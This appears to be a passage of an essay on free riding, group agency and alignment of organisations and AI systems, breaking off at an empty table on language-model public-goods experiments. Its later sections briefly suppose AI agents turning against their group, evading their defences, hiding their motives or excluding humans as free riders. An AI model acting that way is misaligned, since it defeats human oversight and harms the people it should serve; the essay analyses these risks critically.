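The philosopher Ellen Clarke (2013) argues in *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals* that a biological individual needs two kinds of mechanism: a *demarcation mechanism*, which increases or maintains the individual's capacity to take part in selection between individuals, and a *policing mechanism*, which reduces the capacity for selection among its parts.

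Clarke uses "policing" to mean more than catching free riders. It includes a single-cell bottleneck, because that leaves less variation among cells for selection to act on. It also includes a *germ line*, a separate set of cells that produces eggs or sperm, because mutations elsewhere in the body then can't reach the next generation.

Skins, cell walls and other physical boundaries can serve as demarcation mechanisms because they limit mixing, which keeps groups different from each other. *Botryllus schlosseri* is a sea creature that spreads over rocks in colonies. When two colonies meet, they either fuse and share blood vessels or form a barrier of scar tissue. Biologists think the barrier protects a colony from fusing with a lineage that would take more than its share of the offspring. It does not protect the colony from a mutant that arises within it.

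Policing isn't sufficient either. A muscle cell has many mechanisms that keep its parts working together, but the body has suppressed the cell's own capacity to take part in selection. Clarke therefore doesn't consider it an individual, and a biologist studying human evolution has no reason to count how many muscle cells each person has.

Selection inside a group can also stop the group from passing on what made it successful. In one of Clarke's examples, every aphid in a clone carries the same version of a gene at the start of summer, and by the end a mutant version has spread to 80% of them. Clones founded by these aphids will mostly inherit the mutant version, even if the original version made the parent clone do well.

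Cancer rarely has this effect, because most cancers die with the body. Clarke therefore doesn't treat cancer as evidence against the body's individuality, except for cancers that pass between individuals, such as the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils. A person with cancer can plan her own treatment while some of her cells live at the expense of the rest, so an agent can evidently have free riders inside it and still have goals, at least for a time.

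Being an individual in Clarke's sense means being a unit that natural selection can act on, which isn't obviously the same as having goals. In *Pathways to pluralism about biological individuality*, Sterner (2015) examines whether, even within biology, a single definition can serve all the purposes people use the concept for.

### How much free riding can persist?

*Fruit of Preterition* treats excluding outside defectors, policing, and suppressing internal competition as separate conditions. In an animal, the self-destruction of damaged cells is an example of policing. Fair meiosis suppresses competition among genes by giving each of an animal's two copies of a gene an equal chance of entering an egg or sperm.

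Under these conditions, unrelated organisms may come to reproduce only as a unit. If members can't gain by reproducing at each other's expense, each one's descendants depend on how well the whole patch does. The essay is meant to show that this is plausible, not that evolution has to take this path.

The essay also gives a rough formula for how much defection will persist in such a unit. The formula relies on the fact that luck affects how many offspring anything leaves, so selection can't reliably act on very small differences.

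1. In a population of N, selection can reliably favour or remove a trait only if the trait changes fitness by at least about 1/N.
2. Suppose a member gains s in fitness by defecting. Selection among members favours the defection if s is at least 1/N_sub, where N_sub is the size of the population of members.
3. The group loses r times what the member gains, or rs (this r isn't relatedness). Selection among groups can't remove the defection if rs is no more than 1/N_agent, where N_agent is the number of groups.
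4. The defection can therefore evolve and persist if 1/N_sub ≤ s ≤ 1/(r N_agent).

With a million members in a thousand groups, the formula gives these ranges:

| Harm to the group for each unit a member gains (r) | Gains from defection that can persist |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001% to 1% |
| 1 | 0.0001% to 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.0001% to 0.001% |
| More than 1,000 | None |

If r is 1, a defection harms the group by the same percentage that it benefits the member. A defection that gives a member a 0.05% advantage can then last indefinitely, because the group's loss is too small for selection among a thousand groups to affect it. One that gives a 5% advantage harms the group enough for selection to remove it. The essay suggests that r is about 1 if any member can veto what the group does, and very small if members share power equally or can replace each other. A group therefore needs to police its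 members more strictly the more influence each of them has.

This informal argument comes from a blog post, which calls the formula a toy model. The formula treats the harm from each defector separately, but a million members who each did a millionth of the damage needed to destroy the group would together destroy it. It also assumes that members and groups reproduce at the same rate. Cells in a body can divide many times before the body reproduces, which gives a fast-growing mutant more time to spread. The formula gives a reason to expect some free riding in any large group, but it is less useful for predicting how much.

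### When natural selection makes a group an agent

Biologists often describe an animal as if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. In *Capturing the superorganism*, Gardner and Grafen (2009) asked when the same description fits a group. They borrowed the idea of a maximising agent from economics. The group is the agent, its traits are its strategy, and its goal is to reproduce as much as it can.

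They accept this description only if it correctly predicts what natural selection does. They test it with six links between the two, which include the following:

- If every group is doing as well as it could, no gene becomes more common and no rare mutant can spread.
- If every group falls short by the same amount, at least one rare mutant can spread.
- If some groups do better than others, genes become more common to the extent that they go together with a group's success.
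- If no gene is changing in frequency and no rare mutant could spread, every group is doing as well as it could.

All six links hold if the members of each group are clones. Four hold if members differ genetically but all have the same expected number of offspring, a condition Gardner and Grafen call full repression of competition. If members differ genetically and can compete, none of the six holds in general.

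The two sealed groups of 100 in the earlier example show how the description can fail. Each group would have the most offspring if all its members cooperated. But the cooperators' share of the more successful group falls from 80% to 75.3% in one generation, which reduces its average output from 3.4 offspring per member to about 3.3. If the group were maximising its output, that share would rise. It falls even though nobody enters the group and cooperators are becoming more common in the population as a whole. Selection between groups can therefore favour cooperation without turning the groups into agents.

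Repressing competition doesn't fully solve the problem because a group may improve only when several members carry the same new gene. Suppose at least two must carry it. In a clone, a founder with the gene passes it to every member. But if the members are unrelated and only one individual in a million carries the gene, two carriers will almost never be in the same group, so the gene can't spread even though it would improve any group that had two.

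No real species has completely eliminated selection within groups. Gardner and Grafen think the description can still be useful where such selection has a negligible effect, as in honeybee colonies with their egg-removing workers. They also point out that even sterile workers can still be in conflict over how many males and females the colony should raise.

*A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extends the analysis to insect colonies in which only the queen reproduces. All six links hold whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine what the colony does. But if the workers have any control, a colony's success is guaranteed to change gene frequencies as the theory predicts only when the workers are related to the queen. Workers in this model can't lay eggs, so it describes colonies that have already eliminated that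 form of free riding.

If a group becomes an agent only once competition inside it has stopped, it can't have evolved policing in pursuit of its own goals. Gardner and Grafen accept this. They regard policing as a cause of group adaptation, and explain egg removal by its advantage to the individual worker's genes. Michod's *Multi-level selection of the individual organism* instead describes policing among cells as one of the first true functions of a group. In his models, a group grows from one or a few cells, mutations turn some cells into defectors, and other genes that change how the group develops can evolve to limit the damage.

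Michod also treats the change from group to individual as gradual. He measures it by how well a cell would do if it left the group. A single-celled alga that has recently joined others might do nearly as well alone, while a muscle cell couldn't survive. This measure seems better suited to groups that are only partly integrated, which would all fail Gardner and Grafen's test. But cells that can't survive alone can still compete with each other, so dependence doesn't guarantee a common goal.

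### Conflict, cooperation and unity of purpose

*Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis* (Okasha and Paternotte, 2012) showed that Gardner and Grafen's results depend on what it means for selection to have no scope to act. It could mean that no gene now in the population will become more or less common, or that no gene would do so even if the population contained genetic differences it now lacks.

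Suppose some members of a clone get more help than others and leave more offspring. Since the members are genetically identical, this doesn't change the frequency of any existing gene. But a gene that only the favoured members carried would spread. On the broader definition, there is scope for selection inside the clone, and five of the six links hold only if all members of a group have the same fitness. The sixth link follows from two of the others.

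On the narrower definition, clones make a better case for group agency than groups that merely repress competition. Suppose a population has groups of four that contain only type A, only type B, or two of each, and the mixed groups leave the most offspring. If there are as many all-A groups as all-B groups, neither type becomes more common, even though the groups differ in how many offspring they leave. Okasha and Paternotte don't choose between the definitions, so it remains open whether genetic identity or equal fitness is the better reason to treat a group as an agent.

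Aphid clones raise a more serious problem for the claim that eliminating free riders is enough. A clone can satisfy Gardner and Grafen's conditions even if its aphids never interact. It has no free riders because the aphids do nothing together that one of them could free ride on. If one such clone does better than another, that is probably because its individual aphids are better at feeding or escaping predators. George Williams would have called this a fortuitous benefit to the group, not a group adaptation.

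Okasha's later book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) argues that treating an evolved thing as an agent requires *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits contribute to a single overall goal. A bird's wings, eyes and digestion all help it survive and reproduce. Genes that spread at the expense of the whole bird weaken this unity. Policing can protect unity by reducing such conflicts, but it can't create traits that work together.

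Thalos and Andreou (2009), in *Of Human Bonding*, similarly define an agent as a unity that launches action. They argue that skilful performances don't add up to an agent unless something unifies them. For example, ten villagers may each dig a perfect ditch and still flood the pasture if the ditches lead in different directions.

### Honest members who can't agree

Human groups can decide on goals, which is much faster than acquiring them through natural selection. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out what this takes in *Group Agency* (2011). An agent needs beliefs about how things are, preferences about how they should be, and the capacity to act on those preferences in light of its beliefs. A group can meet these conditions if it is organised to form beliefs and preferences as a whole and to act on them. Its beliefs also have to be reasonably consistent, because it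 can't use contradictory beliefs to choose what to do.

Suppose a village council of three will buy ten more cows if there is enough grass to feed them and enough labour to clear more ditches, and not otherwise. All three members do their share of the work and vote honestly.

| | Enough grass? | Enough labour? | Buy the cows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
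| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most members believe there is enough grass, and most believe there is enough labour, but most deny that there is enough of both. The council's views are therefore inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*. Legal scholars had already noticed a version of it in courts where several judges vote on both the issues and the verdict.

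One might hope to fix this with a better voting rule, such as requiring unanimity for a yes. But List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can always avoid the problem if it treats all members alike, treats all questions alike and always produces a complete set of views. For this council, the proof takes three steps:

1. Two members believe there is enough grass, two believe there is enough labour, and two believe there isn't enough of both.
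2. If the council adopts any view that exactly two members hold, it adopts all three of these, which contradict each other.
3. If the council rejects any view that exactly two members hold, it has to adopt the three opposite views. It then believes that there isn't enough grass, that there isn't enough labour, and that there is enough of both.

A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of these requirements. The council could vote only on grass and labour and let those answers determine whether it buys the cows. It would then buy them even though two of its three members think it shouldn't. Or it could vote only on the purchase and have no official view about grass or labour. It wouldn't buy the cows, but it couldn't say what would have to change before it would buy them.

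Voting on the reasons can even lead a group to a conclusion that none of its members accepts. Suppose the purchase also depends on whether the price is fair, and each member doubts a different one of the three conditions. Each condition gets two votes out of three, so the council buys the cows, although all three members think that is a mistake. The philosopher Stephanie Collins notes in *Beyond Individualism* that a group trying to keep its views coherent may adopt a belief that few or none of its members hold. It is therefore reasonable to distinguish what the council believes from what Anna, Ben and Clara believe.

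This procedure also gives members a reason to lie. In the original vote, Ben thinks there is enough grass but opposes the purchase because of the labour. If he says there isn't enough grass, the majority on that question changes and the purchase fails. The council then acts on a view about the grass that two of its three members privately reject. Ben still clears his ditches, so a rule that excludes free riders wouldn't exclude him.

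A group's goals can be inconsistent in the same way as its beliefs. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that majority preferences can be circular. Suppose Anna prefers sheep to cattle and cattle to goats, Ben prefers cattle to goats and goats to sheep, and Clara prefers goats to sheep and sheep to cattle. Two of the three prefer sheep to cattle, two prefer cattle to goats, and two prefer goats to sheep. If the council voted each year between its current herd and the alternatives, it could keep replacing its animals forever. It could avoid this by fixing the order of the votes, but then whoever chose the order could determine the result.

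### Groups that pursue goals despite free riders

The converse question is whether a group with free riders can still be an agent. Collins defines a collective agent as a group with its own decision-making procedure. This procedure uses different reasons from those members use when deciding for themselves, and processes them differently. The group then gives its members roles that together are enough to carry out its decisions. When a lecturer lectures as part of her job, for example, her action is part of the university's action of teaching.

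This definition doesn't require every member to contribute. Suppose a company of 100 people decides to build a bridge that takes the work of 85. If 10 employees draw their salaries and do nothing, the other 90 can still finish the bridge. If 20 do nothing, the company probably can't finish it on time. But it still has the goal, just as someone who fails an exam may still have wanted to pass.

It can also make sense for a company to tolerate some free riding. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that firms exist partly to control shirking, which is hard to detect when people work as a team. Their solution is a supervisor who keeps the money left after paying everyone else, and so has a reason to watch the team. But if another supervisor would cost $50,000 a year and recover only $30,000 of lost work, a company that wants to make money should leave the remaining shirkers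 alone.

This argument is weaker if the free riders run the company. An idle bricklayer reduces how much the company can build, but directors who award themselves the company's money can change what it is trying to do. If they take enough, the company may soon fail. Policing therefore matters most for the members who make decisions. *Fruit of Preterition* likewise concludes that influential members need stricter policing.

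Group agency may also help to prevent free riding. Thalos and Andreou argue that people can bond in ways that change their behaviour and allow a larger unit to coordinate them. The motive for cooperating can then belong to the group, so it doesn't have to be self-interest or altruism. In the ten-household pasture, a household deciding for itself gains 0.7 by staying home. If the households decide as a group, they compare all clearing ditches, which gains each of them 2, with nobody doing so, which gains them nothing.

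If people do reason this way, the membrane claim gets the order partly backwards, since a group might first start acting as a unit and have fewer free riders as a result. But a villager can ask both questions, so someone who agrees that "we" should clear the ditches may still notice that one person could stay home on a cold morning without being missed.

### Which kind of agency needs a boundary?

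The boundary argument best supports the evolutionary notion of a group agent. A clump of cells can't deliberate about its goals, so its traits come to serve the group only if selection between groups shapes them. For that to happen, groups must stay different from each other, which a boundary can help with. There must also be very little competition within each group, which requires policing or close relatedness, and the members must have traits that work together.

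The argument gives much weaker support to the idea that human groups must exclude free riders to have goals. These groups need a way to reach consistent decisions, enough members who will carry them out, and a rule about whose votes count, though that rule can be as open as counting everyone who turns up.

An open rule does make it hard for a group to keep the same goals. Suppose six of ten villagers want to keep cattle on the pasture and four want sheep. If 20 sheep farmers from the next valley come to the meeting and vote, sheep win by 24 votes to six. The newcomers may all be willing to help clear ditches, and the meeting has still made a clear decision that it can carry out. To prevent this result, the cattle farmers would have needed a boundary that limited who could vote. Whether they should have had one depends partly on whether keeping cattle was a good idea.

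## Can organisations and cultures be reliably kept to good goals?

An organisation or culture is *aligned* if it keeps serving the people or purposes it exists for, even under pressure. The villagers could keep cattle on their pasture and its ditches clear for a century and still not be aligned, if the pasture exists to feed the whole valley but feeds only the villagers.

Suppose a charity opens a clinic to treat the poorest people in a city. Its doctors might free ride by selling the medicines and keeping the money. They might instead be honest, devoted colleagues who hide each other's mistakes from patients, which keeps the clinic united but harms outsiders. Or a rival clinic might attract most of the donations by treating healthier patients and reporting better results. If the charity copies it to survive, competition will have replaced the clinic's goal without anyone cheating.

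Careful hiring is a kind of boundary that can keep out doctors who would steal. It can't stop loyal colleagues from covering for each other, and it may make this more likely if the clinic hires for loyalty. It also doesn't change what donors reward.

### Loyalty to colleagues

In *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, Heylighen and Campbell (1995) use the term "clique selfishness" for members' tendency to do whatever is best for their own group, regardless of the consequences for others. They argue that people who work face to face come to see as outsiders the customers they should be serving, other departments, and managers in other buildings. Factory workers usually know which colleagues do careless work, but they help cover it up and feel they are doing the right thing.

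The same closeness can also expose wrongdoing. Heylighen and Campbell say that laboratory co-workers discover most scientific fraud, and that colleagues then ostracise whoever reports it. Members who watch each other closely can therefore keep free riding rare without protecting outsiders.

Leaders are a particular problem because a group can outcompete leaderless rivals even while its leader exploits it. Heylighen and Campbell describe experiments in which five people each held a few playing cards and had to find the best poker hand among them. Groups that communicated through one central person did best, even when that person was the least able of the five. If a coordinator raises a group's output from 100 to 150 and takes 30 of it, the others still have 120, more than they would have without a coordinator.

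### Generosity and hostility

One theory holds that people's generosity to insiders evolved together with hostility to outsiders. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated 20 groups of 26 adults each. Each individual inherits a tendency to be altruistic or not, and to be *parochial* (hostile to other groups) or tolerant. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce 0.02 shared among its whole group, for a net loss of about 0.009. A tolerant individual can gain up to 0.026 from peaceful dealings with another group, which a parochial one forgoes. Both altruism and parochialism are therefore disadvantages within a group.

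Only parochial altruists fight. Each generation goes as follows:

1. Every group meets another. The more parochial members the two groups have, the more likely the meeting is to be hostile.
2. A hostile meeting turns into a war with a probability equal to the difference between the groups' shares of fighters, because evenly matched groups avoid fighting.
3. In a war, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger group wins, it also kills a share of the remaining losers equal to 2.5 times the difference in fighters, and its offspring fill the empty places.
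4. Individuals reproduce according to their payoffs, and about a quarter of the young move to a random group.

Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another are fighters, and everyone else is tolerant. The two groups have a 76% chance of a hostile meeting and about a 15% chance of a war. If the stronger group wins, it kills half of the losers who survived the fighting.

Neither altruism nor parochialism could persist alone. Altruists who don't fight lose out to the free riders beside them, and parochial individuals who don't fight give up the benefits of peace without gaining anything in return. Together, the two traits can spread through conquest. The simulated population spent most of its time in either a peaceful state, where about 4% of individuals were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings were hostile, or a warlike state, where about two-thirds of individuals were parochial altruists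 and three-quarters of meetings were hostile.

When Choi and Bowles reduced migration in their model, parochial altruists became more common and more individuals died in wars. This complicates the membrane claim, because a tighter boundary preserves the differences between groups that allow altruism to spread, but in the model those differences also cause wars.

Choi and Bowles say that teaching can override people's parochialism, and that there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist. According to *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025), most scholars now find the genetic version implausible. Its five studies, with 1,121 participants, tested whether people's preferences instead change with experience of conflict. Participants divided money between themselves and a member of their own group, and then between a member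 of their own group and an outsider.

The results support only parts of the theory. Among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, people in a violent border area were more generous to their own group than people in the interior, but no more biased against a hostile neighbouring group. Americans were more biased when they saw the conflict between two groups as intense, but no more generous to their own side. Generosity also did not usually come with hostility. In the most common combinations of preferences, about three-quarters of the generous responses treated insiders and outsiders alike, compared with about a fifth of the selfish ones.

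Other experiments are also evidence against a general urge to harm outsiders. In *Null results for the steal-framing effect on out-group aggression*, Mifune (2022) gave Japanese students 600 yen each and let them contribute to either of two funds. Both funds helped the students' own group equally, but one also took money from a rival group. In the first experiment, students gave an average of 148 yen to the harmless fund and 55 to the harmful one. Describing the harmful fund as a way to take the rivals' money made no significant difference.

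*The nasty neighbor effect in humans* (Romano, Gross and De Dreu, 2024) found that people from 51 countries competed harder against compatriots than against foreigners in a contest over money. British participants did this even though they also entrusted more money to compatriots than to foreigners.

These games are weak evidence about war, but a field study of a real conflict gives the theory little more support. In *Cooperation and conflict*, Silva and Mace (2014) measured donations to schools and the return of lost letters in Northern Ireland. Conflict was associated with less help for the other religious community, but they found no evidence that it affected help within each community.

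Members of an organisation can harm outsiders without hating them. Böhm and colleagues had fans of two rival German football clubs play a game in which they could help their own side only by harming the other, and the more generous fans harmed the other side more. When Democrats and Republicans played a version that added a harmless way to help their own side, generosity was linked much more strongly to that option than to the harmful one. Generous members of an organisation may therefore do more damage if it gives them no harmless way to help each other.

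### What competition rewards

Suppose half of a city's hospital beds are in clinics that treat the sickest people and half are in clinics that choose profitable patients. If the first group grows by 2% a year and the second by 8%, the first will have 24% of the beds after twenty years and 9% after forty. This can happen without any founder changing their mind. Matsumura and colleagues chose glowing as the criterion for success when they sorted droplets of RNA, but selection among clinics doesn't need anyone to choose a criterion, because whatever helps a clinic last and grow becomes more common.

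This can work in patients' favour, because clinics that treat patients well will grow if patients can recognise good treatment and switch clinics to get it. But Heylighen and Campbell point out that competition between similar firms often rewards waste. Two makers of nearly identical soft drinks may keep raising their advertising spending until it makes up more than half of the price.

They also doubt that competition reliably selects well-run firms. That would require many firms in the same market, with few people moving between them. But executives often make changes at one firm and are hired by another before anyone knows whether the changes worked. As in the genetic models, migration makes the groups more alike, and it can also spread practices that don't help them.

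### Institutions that no longer need people

If institutions serve people partly because they need them, they may serve them less when that need disappears. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could cause this without any sudden takeover:

1. People influence governments, markets and culture through deliberate choices such as voting and buying. They also have influence because these systems depend on their work and thinking.
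2. As AI becomes able to do more of this work, organisations that use it in place of people gain an advantage over the rest.
3. Institutions then have less reason to respond to people, who also find it harder to defend their formal rights.
4. A loss of influence in one system makes it harder to correct the others. People with less economic power, for example, have less influence over the state.

Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could be permanently disempowered even if no AI system disobeys its developer. A company's AI could faithfully pursue the company's goals while the company needs fewer and fewer human workers and customers.

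States with oil revenue depend less on taxpayers, so they offer a partial test of whether governments stay accountable when they need their citizens less. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, followed countries over much longer periods and found no such general effect. Less dependence on citizens may therefore weaken accountability in some places, but strong institutions may be able to preserve it. Even an oil state needs many people to run it, so neither study shows what would happen if a state needed almost nobody.

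*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the argument, estimates that such outcomes are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also argues that letting aligned AI make decisions could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and that society could deal with problems as they appear.

The last point is stronger if people have trustworthy AI advisers that can warn them where a policy is leading. But competition may make it hard to act on the warning. Suppose one company has people review every important decision, while its rival lets AI decide at once. If speed wins customers, the first company may have to drop its reviews even though its managers understand the danger. Governments could tax AI companies and share the proceeds, but people would then depend on the state to keep paying them when it no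 longer needed their work.

### A pledge to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on safety plans and risk reports.

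Anthropic argues that pausing while less careful developers carried on could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. On a critical reading, a pledge to stop matters most when stopping puts a company at a disadvantage, and the new policy gives way in exactly that situation. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026).

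Developers could face the same problem as the ten households with the pasture. They might be better off if they all paused, but no developer can exclude the rest from a safer world, so each may gain by continuing, whatever the others do.

Anthropic argues that pausing alone would make nobody safer. If so, a company that refuses to pause alone isn't free riding, just as a lion isn't free riding when it refuses to hunt large prey by itself. The claim may be true, but a company has an obvious interest in believing it, and every other developer can make the same argument. If all developers paused only when they had a significant lead, none would pause in a close race.

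Companies still sometimes pause voluntarily. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. A limited pause like this can also protect the company itself, so it doesn't show that companies will give up a lasting advantage for everyone's benefit. A national law requiring all developers to meet the same safety standard could remove much of the advantage of continuing while others pause. It wouldn't bind foreign developers unless their governments agreed to similar laws, or unless access to markets or computer chips depended on compliance, as access to markets does in Nordhaus's climate club.

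### Voice, exit and outside checks

Members can resist a bad change by voting or complaining (*voice*) or by leaving (*exit*). There is good experimental evidence that both can reduce free riding. Nosenzo and Tufano found that pairs contributed about twice as much when either player could cancel the game afterwards. In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman let players vote on a fine for failing to cooperate, and sometimes had a computer override the vote. The fine increased cooperation more when the players had chosen it.

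We can learn little from this evidence about harm to outsiders. Villagers can vote fairly to divert a stream from the village below. Exit can make matters worse, because the members who object most may leave first. The economist Albert Hirschman warned in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that easy exit can weaken voice in this way.

Members who object can also tell outsiders. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined fraud at large American companies for *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17% of the cases and auditors 10%, though many of those employees suffered for it. Heylighen and Campbell suggest making minority reports a routine requirement, so that colleagues no longer see dissent as disloyalty. The idea is sensible, but they offer no test of it.

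The evidence for outside auditors is stronger, provided that the organisation doesn't choose and pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80% in this group, and the factories reduced their pollution.

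This experiment bears directly on harm to outsiders, but it relied on a measurable legal limit and a regulator that could punish violations. AI companies have begun promising outside scrutiny without such a regulator. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (September 2026), OpenAI's chief executive pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Matching promises reduce the disadvantage of going first, but the Gujarat results suggest that the promises' effect will depend largely on who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and what happens if they find a problem.

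An organisation could also be made to depend more on the people it serves. In Uganda, Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson organised meetings where villagers and health workers discussed how the local clinic was performing and how villagers would monitor it. They reported in *Power to the People* (2009) that deaths among young children fell by about a third. A larger trial by Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson, *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (2019), found slightly better treatment but no improvement in health. Villagers could complain, but the clinics could keep running regardless because their money came from the government. Giving patients control over funding would make clinics depend on them, though it would work badly if patients couldn't judge their treatment.

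A larger group can change what the smaller groups within it compete for. For example, a health ministry could pay clinics more for treating the sickest patients, so that the clinics serving them grow fastest. *Group Formation and the Evolution of Human Social Organization* describes how trade and repeated dealings can also lead groups to cooperate across their boundaries, while scarcity drives them to compete. Support for nesting groups inside larger ones comes mostly from theory and from case studies such as Ostrom's, which can't separate the effect of nesting from that of other rules.

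Each larger group can develop its own clique selfishness. A health ministry may protect its officials at the expense of patients, or serve its own country by harming another. Heylighen and Campbell see no obvious selection process that would produce an effective organisation of the whole world, because there are no rival worlds to compete with. People would have to design one and correct its mistakes from within.

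## Can AI systems be aligned by making them members of a group?

Developers usually try to align an AI system by giving it rules to follow or people to obey. Softmax, the start-up that takes the body as its model, calls this *hierarchical alignment* and argues that it works only while the rules or people in charge are right. The smarter a system is, the more likely those rules or people are to be wrong about what it should do, so the method would work best on weak systems, where it matters least.

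In Softmax's alternative, *organic alignment*, individuals come to share the goal of keeping their whole group healthy because they need each other, though each still has its own daily work. Emmett Shear's team at Softmax trains agents together in simple game-like worlds by reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. If small groups learn to share goals, each group should act as a single larger agent, which can then learn to align itself with other groups. The company hopes to repeat this until the agents can align with people.

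The mission statement gives no experimental results. Softmax's *Essays and research* lists eight pieces of writing up to October 2026 and presents none of them as a report of an experiment. Softmax now runs online leagues in which people and their coding agents play multiplayer games. These might teach agents to cooperate, depending on what the leagues reward. A league that ranks agents individually could favour free riders, as selection within the two groups of 100 did, unless the ranking gives enough weight to the success of their groups.

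*Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven, 2026) simulates part of the idea with colonies of simple moving agents that need resources to survive. An agent can graze, which works best if it moves more slowly than average, or it can run into a richer agent and receive some of that agent's resources. Agents that stay well supplied reproduce, and those that run short die. Selection among colonies shapes both the process that produces mutations and the part of the neural network that all of a colony's agents share.

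Both ways of getting resources remained in use, so the colonies avoided the collapse that can follow when every member exploits the same source. Most of their performance came from shared behaviour that members inherited. Transfers between agents also increased over the generations, even though selection among colonies didn't directly reward them. A colony can apparently do well while some of its members live partly off what others have grazed. The simulation can't show whether more sophisticated agents would come to care about their group.

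### Cancers and coups

Shear compares a failure of organic alignment to cancer, which can start anywhere in the body, and a failure of hierarchical alignment to a coup, which changes who is in charge and therefore what everyone below does. On this view, an AI that tries to take over everything has already become cancerous. Shear accepts that his approach gives agents more chances to fail, because each must keep itself aligned all the time. He also accepts that good intentions aren't enough, since a body needs both cells that mostly try to stay aligned and an immune system for when they don't.

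The group's immune system might not stop every agent that turns against the group. Suppose a group has 1,000 agents, each with a 0.1% chance a year of turning against the rest (the figures are invented). About one agent would turn each year. If the immune system stops 90% of them, one gets through about every ten years. It would have to stop 99.9% to make the group as safe as a single AI with the same chance of failing and no defences.

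That comparison is somewhat unfair to Shear, because one rogue agent among a thousand equals can do less damage than one that runs everything. But the advantage shrinks if a rogue agent can copy itself quickly, or if attacking is much easier than defending. Elephants keep cancer rare partly because their damaged cells destroy themselves, but it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for AI agents that can understand their defences and look for ways around them.

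Shear replies that once agents share a goal, they get better at staying aligned as they get smarter. That may be true, but developers who use more conventional methods hope for the same effect, so it gives us little reason to prefer his approach.

Softmax also appeals to evolution, which it says has most often aligned living things organically. Evolution can't design anything from the top down, however, so its record doesn't show that engineers should avoid top-down control. That record also supports a narrower claim than the company's. The cells of most bodies share a purpose largely because they descend from one cell and share its genes, and members of a group that merely depend on each other can still compete.

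Another worry is that an agent might help others only because it needs their help, and would have a reason to stop once it no longer does. Kulveit and colleagues have the same worry about institutions that no longer need people.

Shear concedes that his approach can't produce an AI that matches a fixed specification, but he thinks that every specification breaks down in situations its writers didn't foresee, and that an obedient AI will eventually carry out a mistaken or malicious command. He concludes that only an AI that sees itself as part of human civilisation, and chooses to care about it, could be safe. This is an argument about what kind of AI we should want, and it doesn't explain why training agents in groups would produce one.

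Critics have also asked what happens if the agents come to see people as parasites. If AI systems did nearly all the work, most people would in effect be free riders, and a group of agents good at excluding free riders might then exclude us. Groups can include members who give nothing back, as families do when they care for infants and for relatives who will never work again, but this takes a concern for people that mutual dependence doesn't provide. The relationship we want with AI is probably closer to the one between a charity and the people it serves, who don't have to earn its help.

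### Reasoning towards the red button

*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) uses an online poll to explain what Softmax thinks current training leaves out. Everyone presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red survive. Pressing red is safe whatever the others choose, so it looks like the rational choice.

Suppose that 100 people take part and that ten of them, perhaps small children, will press blue whatever anyone tells them. If the other 90 press red, the ten die. If 41 of the 90 press blue, everybody lives, but if only 39 do, 49 people die. The best choice therefore depends on what the others are likely to do, which the argument for red leaves out.

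Agarwal reports that AI models tend to choose blue when they answer quickly and red when they reason at length. He gives no figures and warns that small changes in wording can change the answers. He thinks the pattern arises because developers train models to reason on mathematics and coding problems, where it helps to strip a question down to its formal structure. He proposes adding training that rewards agents for understanding each other and for sustaining cooperation even when someone has an incentive to break it.

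He acknowledges that cooperation among living things has also produced cancers, arms races, slavery and factory farming, and that agents trained together may learn to cheat and hide their motives faster. He still thinks a world of many agents that check each other may be safer than one with a single dominant AI. He also notes that people may one day be the vulnerable ones who pressed blue.

### AI agents in public goods games

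Experiments with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, give Agarwal's observation some support. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted Gürerk's experiment, in which people could choose to join a group with sanctions. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, each agent chose a group with or without sanctions and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Members of the group with sanctions could reward or punish each other on the same terms as in the original experiment.

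| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
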